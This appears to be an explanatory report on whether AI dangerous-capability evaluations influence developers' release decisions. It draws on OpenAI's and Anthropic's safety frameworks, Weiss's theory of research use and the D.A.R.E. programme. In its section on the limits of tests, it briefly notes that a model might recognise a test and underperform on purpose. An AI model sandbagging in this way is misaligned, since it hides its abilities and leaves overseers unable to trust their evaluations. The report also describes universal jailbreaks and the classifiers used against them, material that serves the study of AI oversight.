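# Why dangerous-capability findings may fail to change AI developers' decisions

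## How test results are meant to reach decisions, and three ways findings are used

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks without human direction. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and, increasingly, during training. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out the levels of ability that would concern them, the protective measures they would then take, and who has to approve a release. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

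The companies say that the tests guide what they train and release, but this is hard for outsiders to check. A company that finds something alarming can still release the model, for good or bad reasons, or add protections that it had already planned. Researchers who study how governments use evidence have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, mostly in schools, health services and social programmes, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

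In this report, a finding is a test result together with the evaluators' interpretation of it. For example, the result might be that a model solved 40 of 50 hacking exercises, and the interpretation that it could probably break into a poorly defended company. People who agree about the score can disagree about the interpretation.

### The chain from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step between a test and a decision, so it is a good example. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels the framework describes. The description below follows the April 2025 version.

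Before running any tests, a developer chooses which dangers to look for. OpenAI tracks three areas that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A danger must meet five criteria to be tracked, including that OpenAI can measure the relevant ability. This is sensible, since a threshold that nobody can test for is not much use, but it leaves dangers without a good test outside the main procedure, in a separate group of "research categories" with looser consequences.

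For each tracked area, OpenAI then describes two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says it will take stated measures. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole laboratory cycle without a human. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended critical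 systems without human guidance.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Slower and more expensive work can follow, such as laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, or assessments by outside organisations. To match the effort an attacker would make, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, with the best supporting software they have.

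OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example that shows why. On one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart also worry that a model could recognise a test and underperform on purpose. A developer who treats a low score as proof that a model is safe is therefore reading too much into it.

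The scores go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research. OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test was, rather than a simple comparison of the score with the indicative threshold. This discretion is useful because a mechanical rule would bind the company to the flaws of whichever test it chose. But it also lets the panel explain away an inconvenient score, and readers of the published outcome will often be unable to tell whether the panel weighed the evidence carefully or interpreted it to reach the conclusion it wanted.

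If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI then considers which safeguards (measures that reduce the risk from a capable model) to apply. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter and monitor what users ask, limit access to people it trusts, or protect the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The advisory group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. It aims for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so when the system works as designed, an alarming finding will usually lead to an extra filter or a narrower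 group of customers, and only rarely to a cancelled launch.

The chief executive or a designee decides whether to give approval. The advisory group can make recommendations but cannot block a decision, and the leadership may decide without it. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Test results are meant to inform two kinds of decision. The release decision is whether, when, to whom and with which safeguards to make a model available. The scaling decision is whether to start, continue, delay or stop training a more capable one. For models at its High capability level, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. At the Critical level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. In April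 2025, a Critical model was a remote prospect, and OpenAI wrote that it had none. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

Since then OpenAI has been moving the checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. The company presents these as initial guidelines and says a framework to codify them is still being developed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards in three stages: containment while researchers work on a model, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it, and protection against misuse when customers do. The timing matters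 because a finding that arrives a week before launch can affect the launch, but by then the training run is over and staff may have been using the model for months.

After a major release, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning. Developers usually do this in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. System cards are the best evidence outsiders normally get about how a company handled a finding, but the company also uses them to justify a decision it has already made.

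### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The chain above assumes that when a decision is pending, research supplies the missing information and the decision maker then decides. Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas described this model in 1980, in a passage that the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes. Weiss, an American scholar of programme evaluation, had spent years working with the US government and did not think the model fitted much of what she saw.

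In a 1977 article, *Research for policy's sake*, Weiss argued that officials use research less to reach solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, who used to run research for the Massachusetts education department, worked among people who assumed that using research meant reading a report and then making a decision with it. She writes that the kind of influence Weiss described is probably far more common and much harder to observe.

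Weiss's 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguishes seven meanings of "use", which are listed in AcaWiki's summary of the paper. In the problem-solving meaning, a study helps officials choose how to reach a goal they already agree on. In the "enlightenment" meaning, ideas from many studies gradually shape how people see an issue. In the political meaning, people with settled positions use research to argue for them. In the tactical meaning, an agency benefits from the mere fact that research is under way, for example because it deflects criticism. Later writers mostly reduce the seven meanings to three.

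Instrumental use means that a finding directly changes a specific decision. Conceptual use means that a finding changes how people understand a problem, without settling any particular decision. Symbolic use means that someone uses a finding, or the fact of having tested, to justify a decision reached on other grounds. Some typologies add imposed use, where people act on a finding because a funder, a regulator or a law requires it. People already contrasted symbolic with instrumental use when Weiss wrote, and Knorr (1977) made that contrast the subject of her chapter, *Policymakers' use of social science knowledge: symbolic or instrumental?*

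Buying a house gives an everyday example of each use. Suppose a surveyor's report tells a buyer that there is rot in the roof. If she lowers her offer by the price of a new roof, her use of the report is instrumental. If she loses the house to someone else, but has learned from the report that drainage and roof timbers matter more than kitchens and judges later houses accordingly, her use is conceptual. If she would have bought the house in any condition, and forwards the report's more favourable paragraphs to her doubtful father, her use is symbolic, even if everything in those paragraphs is true.

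Calling the use of a finding symbolic describes the finding's role in a decision, and implies nothing about whether the finding is correct or the decision was good. For example, a developer can use the result of a sound test only symbolically, or change a decision for the worse because of a bad test.

Different decision-makers can use the same document in different ways. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group in Germany produced a guideline on controlling infection in schools, which the federal states were free to adopt or not. *Assessing the impact of an evidence- and consensus-based guideline for controlling SARS-CoV-2* reports that some states appear to have used it instrumentally or conceptually to inform their decisions, while others probably used it symbolically, to confirm directives they already had. *Reframing knowledge translation for health policy in Kenya* describes a similar mixture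 among Kenyan policymakers. An analysis of the country's health workforce helped them see where to direct resources, because the figures fitted into existing planning and budgeting procedures. In other cases, officials used research to defend decisions they had already made, and valued it for its reputation for objectivity. Similarly, better and more independent AI tests are more useful to developers who want to learn from the results, but also to those who want to justify what they have already decided.

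Weiss thought instrumental use was rare and happened mostly in what she called "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". She wrote that it takes "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to steer a decision directly. In her account, there must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have identified what information is needed. The research must fit the actual choices, give clear and well-supported results, arrive while the decision makers are still deliberating, make sense to them, and not run against strong political interests.

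AI developers meet many of these conditions better than Weiss's officials did. A release is a well-defined decision, a named person makes it, and the company commissions the tests for that purpose and can schedule them before the launch. A safety framework is in effect an attempt to deliberately create the circumstances that Weiss thought came together only by luck. It cannot so easily ensure that results are clear or that no strong interests oppose them. Capability tests are often ambiguous, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart give, and a developer with a finished model and waiting customers has a very strong interest in results that allow the release. If Weiss was right about the conditions, these two problems are likely reasons for findings to have little effect on decisions.

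Conceptual use deserves more credit than it tends to get from critics of AI companies, who count anything short of a cancelled launch as failure. Leaders who conclude from a test that models will soon be able to attack networks by themselves may approve a security budget, set a new threshold or change their research plan a year later. But Weiss warned that partial, oversimplified or wrong ideas spread the same way, and that the result may resemble "endarkenment".

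Symbolic use also has some value. The National Research Council notes that once policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. A developer that defends a release by citing its tests concedes that tests are relevant and gives outsiders something specific to dispute. This seems better than giving no reasons for a release, but much less useful than a test that could have changed the decision.

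### When a finding has made a difference

In a 1981 review of research on how organisations use evaluations, Laura Leviton and Edward Hughes offered a test for telling real use from the appearance of it. There should be evidence that people would have thought or acted differently without the finding. This test counts conceptual use because it includes changes in what people think. The William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on young people and on how research affects policy, asks nearly the same question, whether the evidence changed what would otherwise have happened.

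The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the developer would have decided without the finding. People usually look at whether the decision changed instead, which can overstate or understate the finding's influence.

A developer can use a finding without changing its decision. A house buyer whose surveyor finds a sound roof goes ahead at the price she offered, but she would have acted on a bad report. A developer may plan a release, get a reassuring result and release. It may also get a worrying result, take it seriously, and conclude that the benefits still outweigh the risk. Or it may have responded before the formal finding. OpenAI says that it starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any official determination, and that it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. On launch day such a company will seem to have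 changed nothing, because it had already responded to early signs from testing. A finding may also change the next decision but not the current one.

A changed decision is also unreliable evidence that a safety finding had any influence. Between a test and a launch, a competitor may release a product, a journalist may ask questions, a law may come into force, or computing capacity may run short. Any of these can delay a model or narrow its audience, and a safety finding is the most respectable reason to give in public. The 2018 review *Looking both ways* points out that symbolic use is hard to measure because policymakers may not admit to it or be aware of it, so observers end up judging their motives.

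Interviews are of limited help in working out how a finding was used. According to the National Research Council, people who use research are unlikely to be able to make sharp distinctions about how they used it. Information from a study blends with what colleagues said, what the budget allows and what everyone already believed. One decision can also involve several kinds of use. A chief executive may be persuaded by a finding, adopt a safeguard because of it, and then cite it in a press release. Judgments about any single case will therefore usually be a matter of degree, and it is better to say which part of a decision a finding plausibly changed than to classify the whole episode as one of the three kinds of use.

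### An invented example with numbers

A small calculation with invented figures shows how a developer can completely believe an informative finding and still act no differently.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a finished model, and releasing it is worth 1 unit to the company. Before any test, there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. The company's test detects 80% of dangerous models and falsely flags 20% of harmless ones.

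Among a thousand such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 harmless models. Of the 260 models with a positive result, 80 (about 31%) would be dangerous, compared with 20 (about 3%) of the 740 with a negative result. A positive result therefore roughly triples the chance that a model is dangerous, but the model is still more likely to be harmless because harmless models are much more common to begin with.

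The company can release the model without safeguards, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. Safeguards reduce the value of a release by 0.5, because of engineering work, delay and annoyed customers, and they remove 90% of the risk. Withholding is worth 0. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous and L is the loss that the developer itself bears from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, then release without safeguards is worth 1 − pL on average, and release with safeguards is worth 0.5 − 0.1pL. The table gives the values for two sizes of loss.

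| Loss to the developer | Test result | Chance of danger | Plain release | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no test | 10% | **0.85** | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1.5 | positive | 31% | **0.54** | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1.5 | negative | 3% | **0.96** | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | no test | 10% | **0.50** | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | positive | 31% | −0.54 | **0.35** | 0 |
| 5 | negative | 3% | **0.86** | 0.49 | 0 |

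With a loss of 1.5, plain release is the developer's better choice whatever the test shows. An honest developer that updates its beliefs correctly would still choose it, because the new belief is not strong enough to justify the cost of safeguards. The test therefore has no value for this decision. If the developer runs it anyway, it has some other reason, such as learning for the future, satisfying a regulator, or being able to say that it tested.

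With a loss of 5, a positive result moves the developer from plain release to release with safeguards. With safeguards this good, withholding would be the best choice after a positive result only if the loss exceeded about 16. A count of cancelled launches would therefore show no influence from this test, even though every positive result changed the developer's decision.

The example also shows that an outsider can infer little from the sequence of events. If the developer's loss were 6 instead of 5, it would prefer safeguards even without a test, by 0.44 to 0.40. If the test then came back positive and the developer released the model with safeguards, an outsider would see the same sequence as with a loss of 5: an alarming result, then protections, then a system card that links the two. But the positive finding changes the decision only when the loss is 5. With a loss of 6, the developer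 would have used safeguards anyway, and only a negative result would have changed its decision, by persuading it to drop them.

Leviton and Hughes's test can miss the value of testing for dangerous capabilities. If the developer with a loss of 5 gets a negative result, it releases plainly, as it would have done without testing, so the finding changes no action. But a positive result would have changed what it did, so testing and being ready to act on the result were still worth a good deal (about 0.23 on these numbers, averaged over both results). For judging a company, this readiness seems more important than whether a particular finding changed its decision, but it is harder to see because it shows only when a bad result comes in.

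A better test or a larger loss would make the test matter to the developer with a loss of 1.5. If false alarms fell from 20% to 2%, a positive result would mean an 82% chance of danger, and the developer would choose safeguards. The loss could grow through legal liability or angry customers, for example. The calculation counts only the developer's own loss, so even if a dangerous release caused everyone else fifty times that loss, the developer's choice would stay the same. A rule can make up for this by committing the developer to safeguards after any positive result. Such a commitment changes the decision only when the developer would rather not keep it, and here keeping it would leave the developer about 0.08 worse off per positive result than its preferred choice.

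A finding is binding here if a named decision must change in response, unless an identified person openly overrides it. OpenAI's framework, as written, comes fairly close. It sets consequences for each threshold and names a final decision maker, but it leaves room for judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Real developers don't have numbers this neat. Nobody knows the true share of dangerous models or what fraction of them a test catches, and a figure of 80% would require confidence about exactly the failures that Barnett and Thiergart say testers cannot rule out. Real companies can also wait, retest, or release to a hundred customers instead of a million. But the main result does not rely on the particular figures: whether a finding changes a decision depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on the finding.

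### Four questions to put to a case

It makes sense, then, to take any documented case apart before calling it a success or a failure of testing.

The question of what was found covers the result, how the evaluators interpreted it, how sure they were, and whether anyone inside or outside the company interpreted it differently.

A finding can only change a decision that is still open. If the company is already selling the model, the open decision may be whether to add a filter. If it has already published the weights, the only decisions left may be about the next model.

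An account of what a developer decided should specify the safeguards, audience and timing, because most changes to a decision involve these details, and "they released it" leaves them out.

Good evidence that a finding changed a decision would be a dated plan from before the test that the company then altered, a rule that tied that result to that consequence, or a similar model that scored lower on the test and was released under less strict conditions. A company's own statement that it acted because of the finding is also some evidence, but a company that had already decided would publish the same statement.

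## A drug-education programme that survived its evaluations

Weiss returned to the question of how officials use research when she studied Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E. The programme began in Los Angeles in 1983, when the city's police and school district started sending uniformed officers into classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. Evaluators repeatedly found that it had little or no lasting effect on drug use, yet it remained the most popular programme of its kind in the United States. Weiss, Erin Murphy-Graham and Sarah Birkeland asked why, and published their answer in *An Alternate Route to Policy Influence* (American Journal of Evaluation, 2005). *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice* (Berman and Fox, 2009) summarises that article and a companion paper, and adds interviews with Weiss and with D.A.R.E. officials.

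The original curriculum had 17 weekly lessons of 45 minutes to an hour, mostly for fifth and sixth graders, aged about 10 to 12. The officers covered the harm drugs do, ways of saying no, self-esteem, stress and gang pressure.

An early evaluation helped the programme spread. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), a 1986 study for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, found "positive results", and the department then gave D.A.R.E. $140,000 to go nationwide.

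### What the evaluations measured and found

Most evaluations compared pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. with similar pupils who had not. Both groups answered questions about tobacco, alcohol and sometimes marijuana, and about things that might affect drug use, such as attitudes, self-esteem and the ability to resist peer pressure.

CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of programme ratings, describes two of the larger studies. In Illinois, researchers matched 18 pairs of schools and followed the pupils for two years. They assigned urban and suburban schools to D.A.R.E. at random, but not rural ones, to limit the officers' travel. Just after the lessons, D.A.R.E. pupils were half as likely as the others to have increased their smoking. This effect wore off within a year, and after two years the groups did not differ significantly in smoking or drinking. In Lexington, Kentucky, researchers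 followed 2,071 pupils from 31 schools until most were in tenth grade, and found no significant difference in cigarette, alcohol or marijuana use.

The comparison schools in Lexington taught other drug-education lessons, so the study there shows only that D.A.R.E. worked no better than those lessons. This was arguably more useful to a school district than a comparison with no drug education, since state law required the district to run some prevention programme.

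Researchers also pooled the studies. They expressed the results as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much pupils vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) combined eight rigorous evaluations and found short-term effects on drug use between 0.00 and 0.11, with an average of 0.06. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) combined 20 studies, using the longest follow-up in each, and found effects of 0.05 for drug use and 0.10 for attitudes and social skills. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 means that the average D.A.R.E. pupil did better than about 52% of the comparison group, against 50% for a programme with no effect.

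The most favourable result in Pan and Bai's set, 0.36, came from a study with only 28 comparison pupils, whom the researchers questioned right after the programme. The longest follow-up, at ten years, gave −0.05, slightly favouring pupils without D.A.R.E.

The finding that attracted the most press attention was more damaging to the programme but less certain. In 1998, Dennis Rosenbaum and Gordon Hanson reported on 1,798 pupils tracked for six years. Among suburban pupils, drug use was 3 to 5 percentage points higher in the D.A.R.E. group. This result applied to only one subgroup, and Pan and Bai put the study's overall effect on drug use at 0.01. The evidence that D.A.R.E. did little is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

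### Sixteen districts and their reasons

Weiss told Berman and Fox that she had expected to find that districts kept D.A.R.E. because nobody there was paying attention to the research. Her team chose Colorado, Illinois, Kentucky and Massachusetts because researchers had already completed large evaluations there, so local officials were likely to have heard of the results. The team picked four districts in each state, and eight of the sixteen were using D.A.R.E. when the study began in 2001. The team interviewed the people in each district who decided which drug prevention programme to run, according to *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's class notes from a talk by Weiss.

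This design is good for learning how officials reasoned, but it cannot show what share of American districts gave up the programme. It probably also overstates how well informed officials were in states without a big evaluation.

The interviews quickly disproved Weiss's assumption. Few of the officials had read the studies themselves, but almost all had seen or read something about the negative findings, and some showed the interviewers newspaper clippings. Six of the districts had dropped D.A.R.E. in the previous few years, and the research had played some part in each decision.

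Research played quite different parts in three districts' decisions to end D.A.R.E. (the district names are pseudonyms). In "Gardner", Illinois, the health coordinator's husband saved her a critical magazine article, and the district dropped the programme in 1998. This is close to instrumental use. In "Marlboro", Kentucky, the city manager and a police lieutenant already thought D.A.R.E. ineffective, and ended it after newspaper stories confirmed their view. In "Orchard Grove", Massachusetts, a persistent local critic used the evaluations to persuade the town's governing board to end the programme against the school superintendent's wishes. The critic used the research to support an existing position, but the board may well have learned something from it.

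Officials who kept D.A.R.E. often accepted the findings but disputed their relevance. Many had never expected much effect on drug use. A Massachusetts school board member called it "silly" to think that D.A.R.E. alone would reduce it, and Weiss said in her talk that officials knew an hour a week could do little to change teenagers' behaviour five years later. They cared more about the contact between police and children. After the shootings at Columbine High School, D.A.R.E. officers at a nearby Colorado school helped reassure pupils that it was safe to go back in. A Massachusetts police chief said he could now just pick up the phone whenever he needed anything from the school department.

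The evaluators had tested part of this argument. Several studies measured pupils' attitudes to the police, and in Rosenbaum's work the improvement faded within a year or two. But the evaluators had not measured whether police departments and schools worked together better, the benefit the police chief described. In *Just Say No to D.A.R.E.*, Rosenbaum (2007) rejected the whole defence because D.A.R.E. had sold itself exclusively as drug prevention. This is a fair complaint against the organisation, but a district can reasonably keep a programme for a benefit its sellers did not advertise. It would then need to ask whether lessons costing at least $100 per pupil, by one estimate that Pan and Bai cite, were a sensible way to get that benefit.

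Other officials said their D.A.R.E. programme was better than the ones in the studies. A study of averages can't rule this out for any single district. But Pan and Bai found that the effects on drug use varied no more between studies than chance would produce, so there is little sign that D.A.R.E. worked well in some places.

Lobbying by D.A.R.E. officials also influenced some decisions, and many districts had no obviously better option. In the Center for Court Innovation's interview *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita at Harvard Graduate School of Education* (2008), Weiss said the main reason people keep doing what they are doing is "that they don't know what else to do". She described the districts' reasoning overall as a mixture of "rationality and rationalization". That seems right to me as a description of the interviews with district officials. But the interviews can't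 show how much of each there was, because an official who had kept D.A.R.E. for political reasons would probably not say so.

### How D.A.R.E. responded, and how long districts kept it

D.A.R.E. America, the organisation that runs the programme, at first welcomed a national study by the Research Triangle Institute, but publicly criticised it once the preliminary results came out in 1993. The National Institute of Justice declined to publish the full report, though it acknowledged in its own summary that the short-term effects on drug use were small and that only the effect on tobacco use was statistically significant. Rosenbaum later accused D.A.R.E. America of using lawyers to sue or threaten its critics.

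One of its defences was that researchers had tested an old curriculum. Richard Clayton, who led the Kentucky evaluation, replied in Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo* that there was only "a slightly changed curriculum". This defence is sometimes legitimate, because a long follow-up tests lessons that are years old. But an organisation that revises its lessons often enough can use it against every long-term study.

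D.A.R.E. America also argues on its website that so few elementary-school children use illegal drugs that nobody could have expected a measurable reduction. This would be a good reply to a study that ended with the lessons, but the Kentucky researchers followed pupils until they were 16 or 17. D.A.R.E. America's stronger argument is that the programme has benefits nobody measured, and it quotes Clayton agreeing that his research largely ignored them. It also cites the companion paper by Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation*, as documentation of the "profound support" for D.A.R.E., and this citation is a fairly clear case of symbolic use.

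By 1998 the criticism had reached Congress, where a House subcommittee called on D.A.R.E. America to revise its curriculum. Federal officials brought the organisation's leaders together with researchers that May, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, then committed $14 million to develop and test new lessons. Glenn Levant, who led D.A.R.E. America, told the New York Times in 2001, "I'm not saying it was effective, but it was state of the art". In 2009 the organisation adopted a different middle-school curriculum, *keepin' it REAL*, which university researchers had developed.

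Local change was slow. Weiss said in her talk that many of the districts her team visited were cutting back or ending D.A.R.E. about eight years after the first evaluation results. She said this was because teenage drug use no longer felt like the crisis it had been in the early 1980s, and because years of bad findings had gradually changed how people thought about the programme. In *US state government and DARE*, Petrosino, Birkeland and colleagues (2006) drew on 30 interviews and found a similar course at state level, where D.A.R.E. expanded, then withstood the negative evidence for a period, and then declined.

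The national figures do not show such a decline. The National Institute of Justice reported that 52% of districts used D.A.R.E. in at least one school, while D.A.R.E. America put the share above 75% in 2007. The later figure is the organisation's own, and a district that cut the programme from ten schools to one might still count as a user. The new curriculum may also have brought some districts back.

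### Why some districts dropped it without being persuaded

Federal money had helped bring D.A.R.E. into schools. As Ennett and colleagues noted, it was the only drug prevention programme that Congress named in the Drug-Free Schools and Communities Act of 1986, and part of the money for state governors was reserved for programmes like it.

Later, the federal government used its funding to push districts towards programmes backed by evidence. In 1998 it released a preliminary list of "effective" or "promising" approaches to drug prevention, and in 2002 Congress wrote the list into law. D.A.R.E. was not on it, despite vigorous objections from D.A.R.E. America. The law did not explicitly forbid districts to use the programme, but Berman and Fox report that many local officials thought it did.

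Suppose a superintendent knew the evaluations but thought they had missed the point, and valued having an officer in the school. She would still have had a strong reason to drop D.A.R.E. once she believed that running it would put the district's federal drug-education money at risk. The evaluations would then have changed her decision through the federal government, without changing her opinion of the programme, which is the "alternate route" in the 2005 article's title.

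Weiss, Murphy-Graham and Birkeland called this imposed use, because the requirement to act on the evidence came from outside. The William T. Grant Foundation later adopted the term. A superintendent who uses a finding instrumentally is convinced by it and has judged that it bears on her choice, whereas under imposed use a federal agency has made that judgement for her, and she may never have read an evaluation.

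The influence of a magazine article can be hard to separate from concern about funding. Gardner dropped D.A.R.E. in the same year that the preliminary list appeared, so concern about funding may have contributed to that decision even if an article seems to explain it.

### Doubts about the approved list

Imposed use stops officials from ignoring good evidence, but it makes every district depend on the federal government's judgement. Weiss and her colleagues had serious doubts about that judgement, which they set out most fully in a 2008 paper, *The Fairy Godmother—and Her Warts*. They thought the requirement had usefully reduced support for D.A.R.E., but that the evidence for some approved programmes was limited or questionable and that the procedure for choosing them appeared biased. It also gave little weight to local educators' professional judgement or to whether a programme suited a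 particular place.

Dennis Gorman and Charles Huber went further in 2009, after reanalysing D.A.R.E. data. Berman and Fox quote their suggestion that D.A.R.E. might differ from many listed programmes less in what happened in the classroom than in how researchers analysed and reported the data. For example, suppose a programme has no effect, and its evaluators test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level. They have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result in the programme's favour. The programme would then look effective if they reported mainly that result, but like a failure if they reported all 20.

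D.A.R.E. America also called it unfair that independent researchers had carried out the main early studies of its programme, while the people who wrote most similar curricula had evaluated their own. Such evaluations need not be wrong, but people evaluating their own curriculum have more reason to look for a favourable result.

The history of *keepin' it REAL* partly supports these doubts. When D.A.R.E. America adopted the curriculum, it was on another federal agency's register of evidence-based programmes, and D.A.R.E. America credits it with reducing marijuana, tobacco and alcohol use by 32% to 44%. CrimeSolutions later reviewed three studies of it and rated the evidence from each as inconclusive. Weiss said in 2008 that forty years of evaluations had produced no "blockbuster successes" in drug education, only curricula that were marginally better than others. Districts that switched to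 an approved programme therefore had good evidence that the old D.A.R.E. lessons did little, but not necessarily that the replacement would do more.

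## Claude Opus 4: released in May 2025 with stronger safeguards

Before releasing a model with its ordinary protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), Anthropic required itself to show that the model was not too dangerous for them. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic said it could not show this. The company released it on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections, called ASL-3. On the same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, with ASL-2 protections.

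### The threshold and the protections

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the relevant threshold, CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The help is measured against what the same people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons because they could start a pandemic. It ran no chemical tests itself and relied on a US government agency for nuclear and radiological tests.

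ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard requires Anthropic to make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse. One such attempt is a jailbreak, a prompt that can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences, because an attacker would need repeated help with the many steps of making a weapon.

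According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main defence is a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also searches past conversations for attempts that got through, and pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. The classifiers use some extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic can exempt organisations it has vetted.

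The security standard is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without classifiers. It requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against state programmes that specifically target it. The company added more than 100 controls. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are very large files, so a slow enough connection would give the company time to notice a theft.

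If these protections are not ready, the policy also lets Anthropic use temporary measures that give the same level of assurance. If it has no such measures, it must withdraw the model from use or, if the problem is security, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any equally or more capable model until the security standard is in place. So a finding about biology could, on paper, stop both a release and a training run.

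### What the biological tests found

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training, including some without safety training, and reported the highest scores any version reached to its decision makers. One team ran the tests and another criticised the first team's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decided which protections the model needed.

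Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes ten biological tests. In the most direct one, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calls the ratio between a model group's score and the internet group's score "uplift", and for Opus 4 it was 2.53.

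The table compares the main results with the lines Anthropic had drawn. The scores on the long virology tasks allow five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable risk up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
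| Virology troubleshooting questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | A workable design that also evades screening | No | No |

These results are mixed. Opus 4 was above the "rule-in" line on one virology task, but its uplift in the planning trial was low enough to be considered acceptable. It did slightly worse than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts on the troubleshooting questions, so that test could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

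Anthropic judged the planning result too close to rule out ASL-3, even though it was below the 2.8 threshold. This seems reasonable because the numbers are rough. The averages for Opus 4 and the internet group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. Moving both to the ends of their margins gives an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

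Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

### Reasoning from "cannot rule out"

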